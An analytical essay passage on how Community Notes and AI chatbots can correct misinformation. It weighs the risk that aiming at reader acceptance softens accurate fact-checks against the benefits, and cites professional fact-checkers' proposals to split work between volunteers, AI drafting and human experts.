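Evidence can persuade people who have little trust in its source. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated drop in belief was between 7 and 14 points, depending on the subgroup. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the chatbot conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on special trust in AI. But all these participants had agreed to take part, and researchers usually pay such participants. On a social platform, trust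 may determine whether someone reads the correction at all, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand themselves doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

The case against adapting a fact-check is that a fact-checker who seeks agreement will end up softening true statements or not publishing them. For example, "experts disagree" offends fewer people than "someone cut the quotation". Accurate notes about the Los Angeles vote count never appeared because raters could not agree on them. Trying to change what readers believe can also lead a fact-checker to overstate the evidence, since this may move a sceptical reader closer to the truth. Methods that make readers more receptive to a text also work when the text is wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when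 it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

Defenders can answer that the Los Angeles notes stayed hidden because publication required approval. A fact-checker could instead publish whatever passes an accuracy test and use readers' reactions only to choose among the versions that pass. This answers the charge of suppression but only partly answers the charge of softening, because readers may still favour the version with the fewest awkward details. The small loss of accuracy in the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the pressure to soften is real. Aiming at acceptance seems justified if accuracy comes first and someone other than the audience decides what counts as accurate.

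### Who should set the balance?

On Community Notes, raters apply rules that X sets. X chose the bridging threshold, the quota for AI writers and the filters that discard drafts, so it has already decided how much approval an accurate note needs. Raters from opposing sides give the result a legitimacy that a company's own judgement would lack, but they can't be expected to open every link.

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires its members to be non-partisan, disclose their sources and methods, and correct their errors openly. The interviewees complained that on Community Notes nobody can tell who writes the notes, who rates them or what standards they apply. One called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They also said that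 the need for consensus delays or blocks notes on polarising topics.

Most did not want to replace the volunteers. They proposed that volunteers with AI help check simple, low-stakes claims, such as old photographs presented as new, while professionals investigate claims that are contested, complex or potentially harmful. They were open to AI drafting and summarising, but wanted people to make the final decision.

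The interviewees' views deserve weight, but they are not neutral, because the spread of Community Notes threatens their authority and funding. All of them used generative AI at work, so they may be more open to it than their colleagues. The interviews covered their opinions of Community Notes and of AI within it, not who should decide how much accuracy to trade for acceptance.

Still, their division of labour suggests an answer. Professionals could define what no version of a fact-check may change and audit a sample of published versions. Raters could choose among versions that meet that standard, and on simple claims, publication could still require their approval. The platform would run the system and publish its rules, including how it assigns claims to each group. In the model that Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts propose, AI makes that assignment first. If it treated the Los Angeles rumour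 as a simple claim about a vote total, the notes would go to the raters, who would deadlock again. Contributors would then need a way to pass the claim on to professionals, which the proposal includes.
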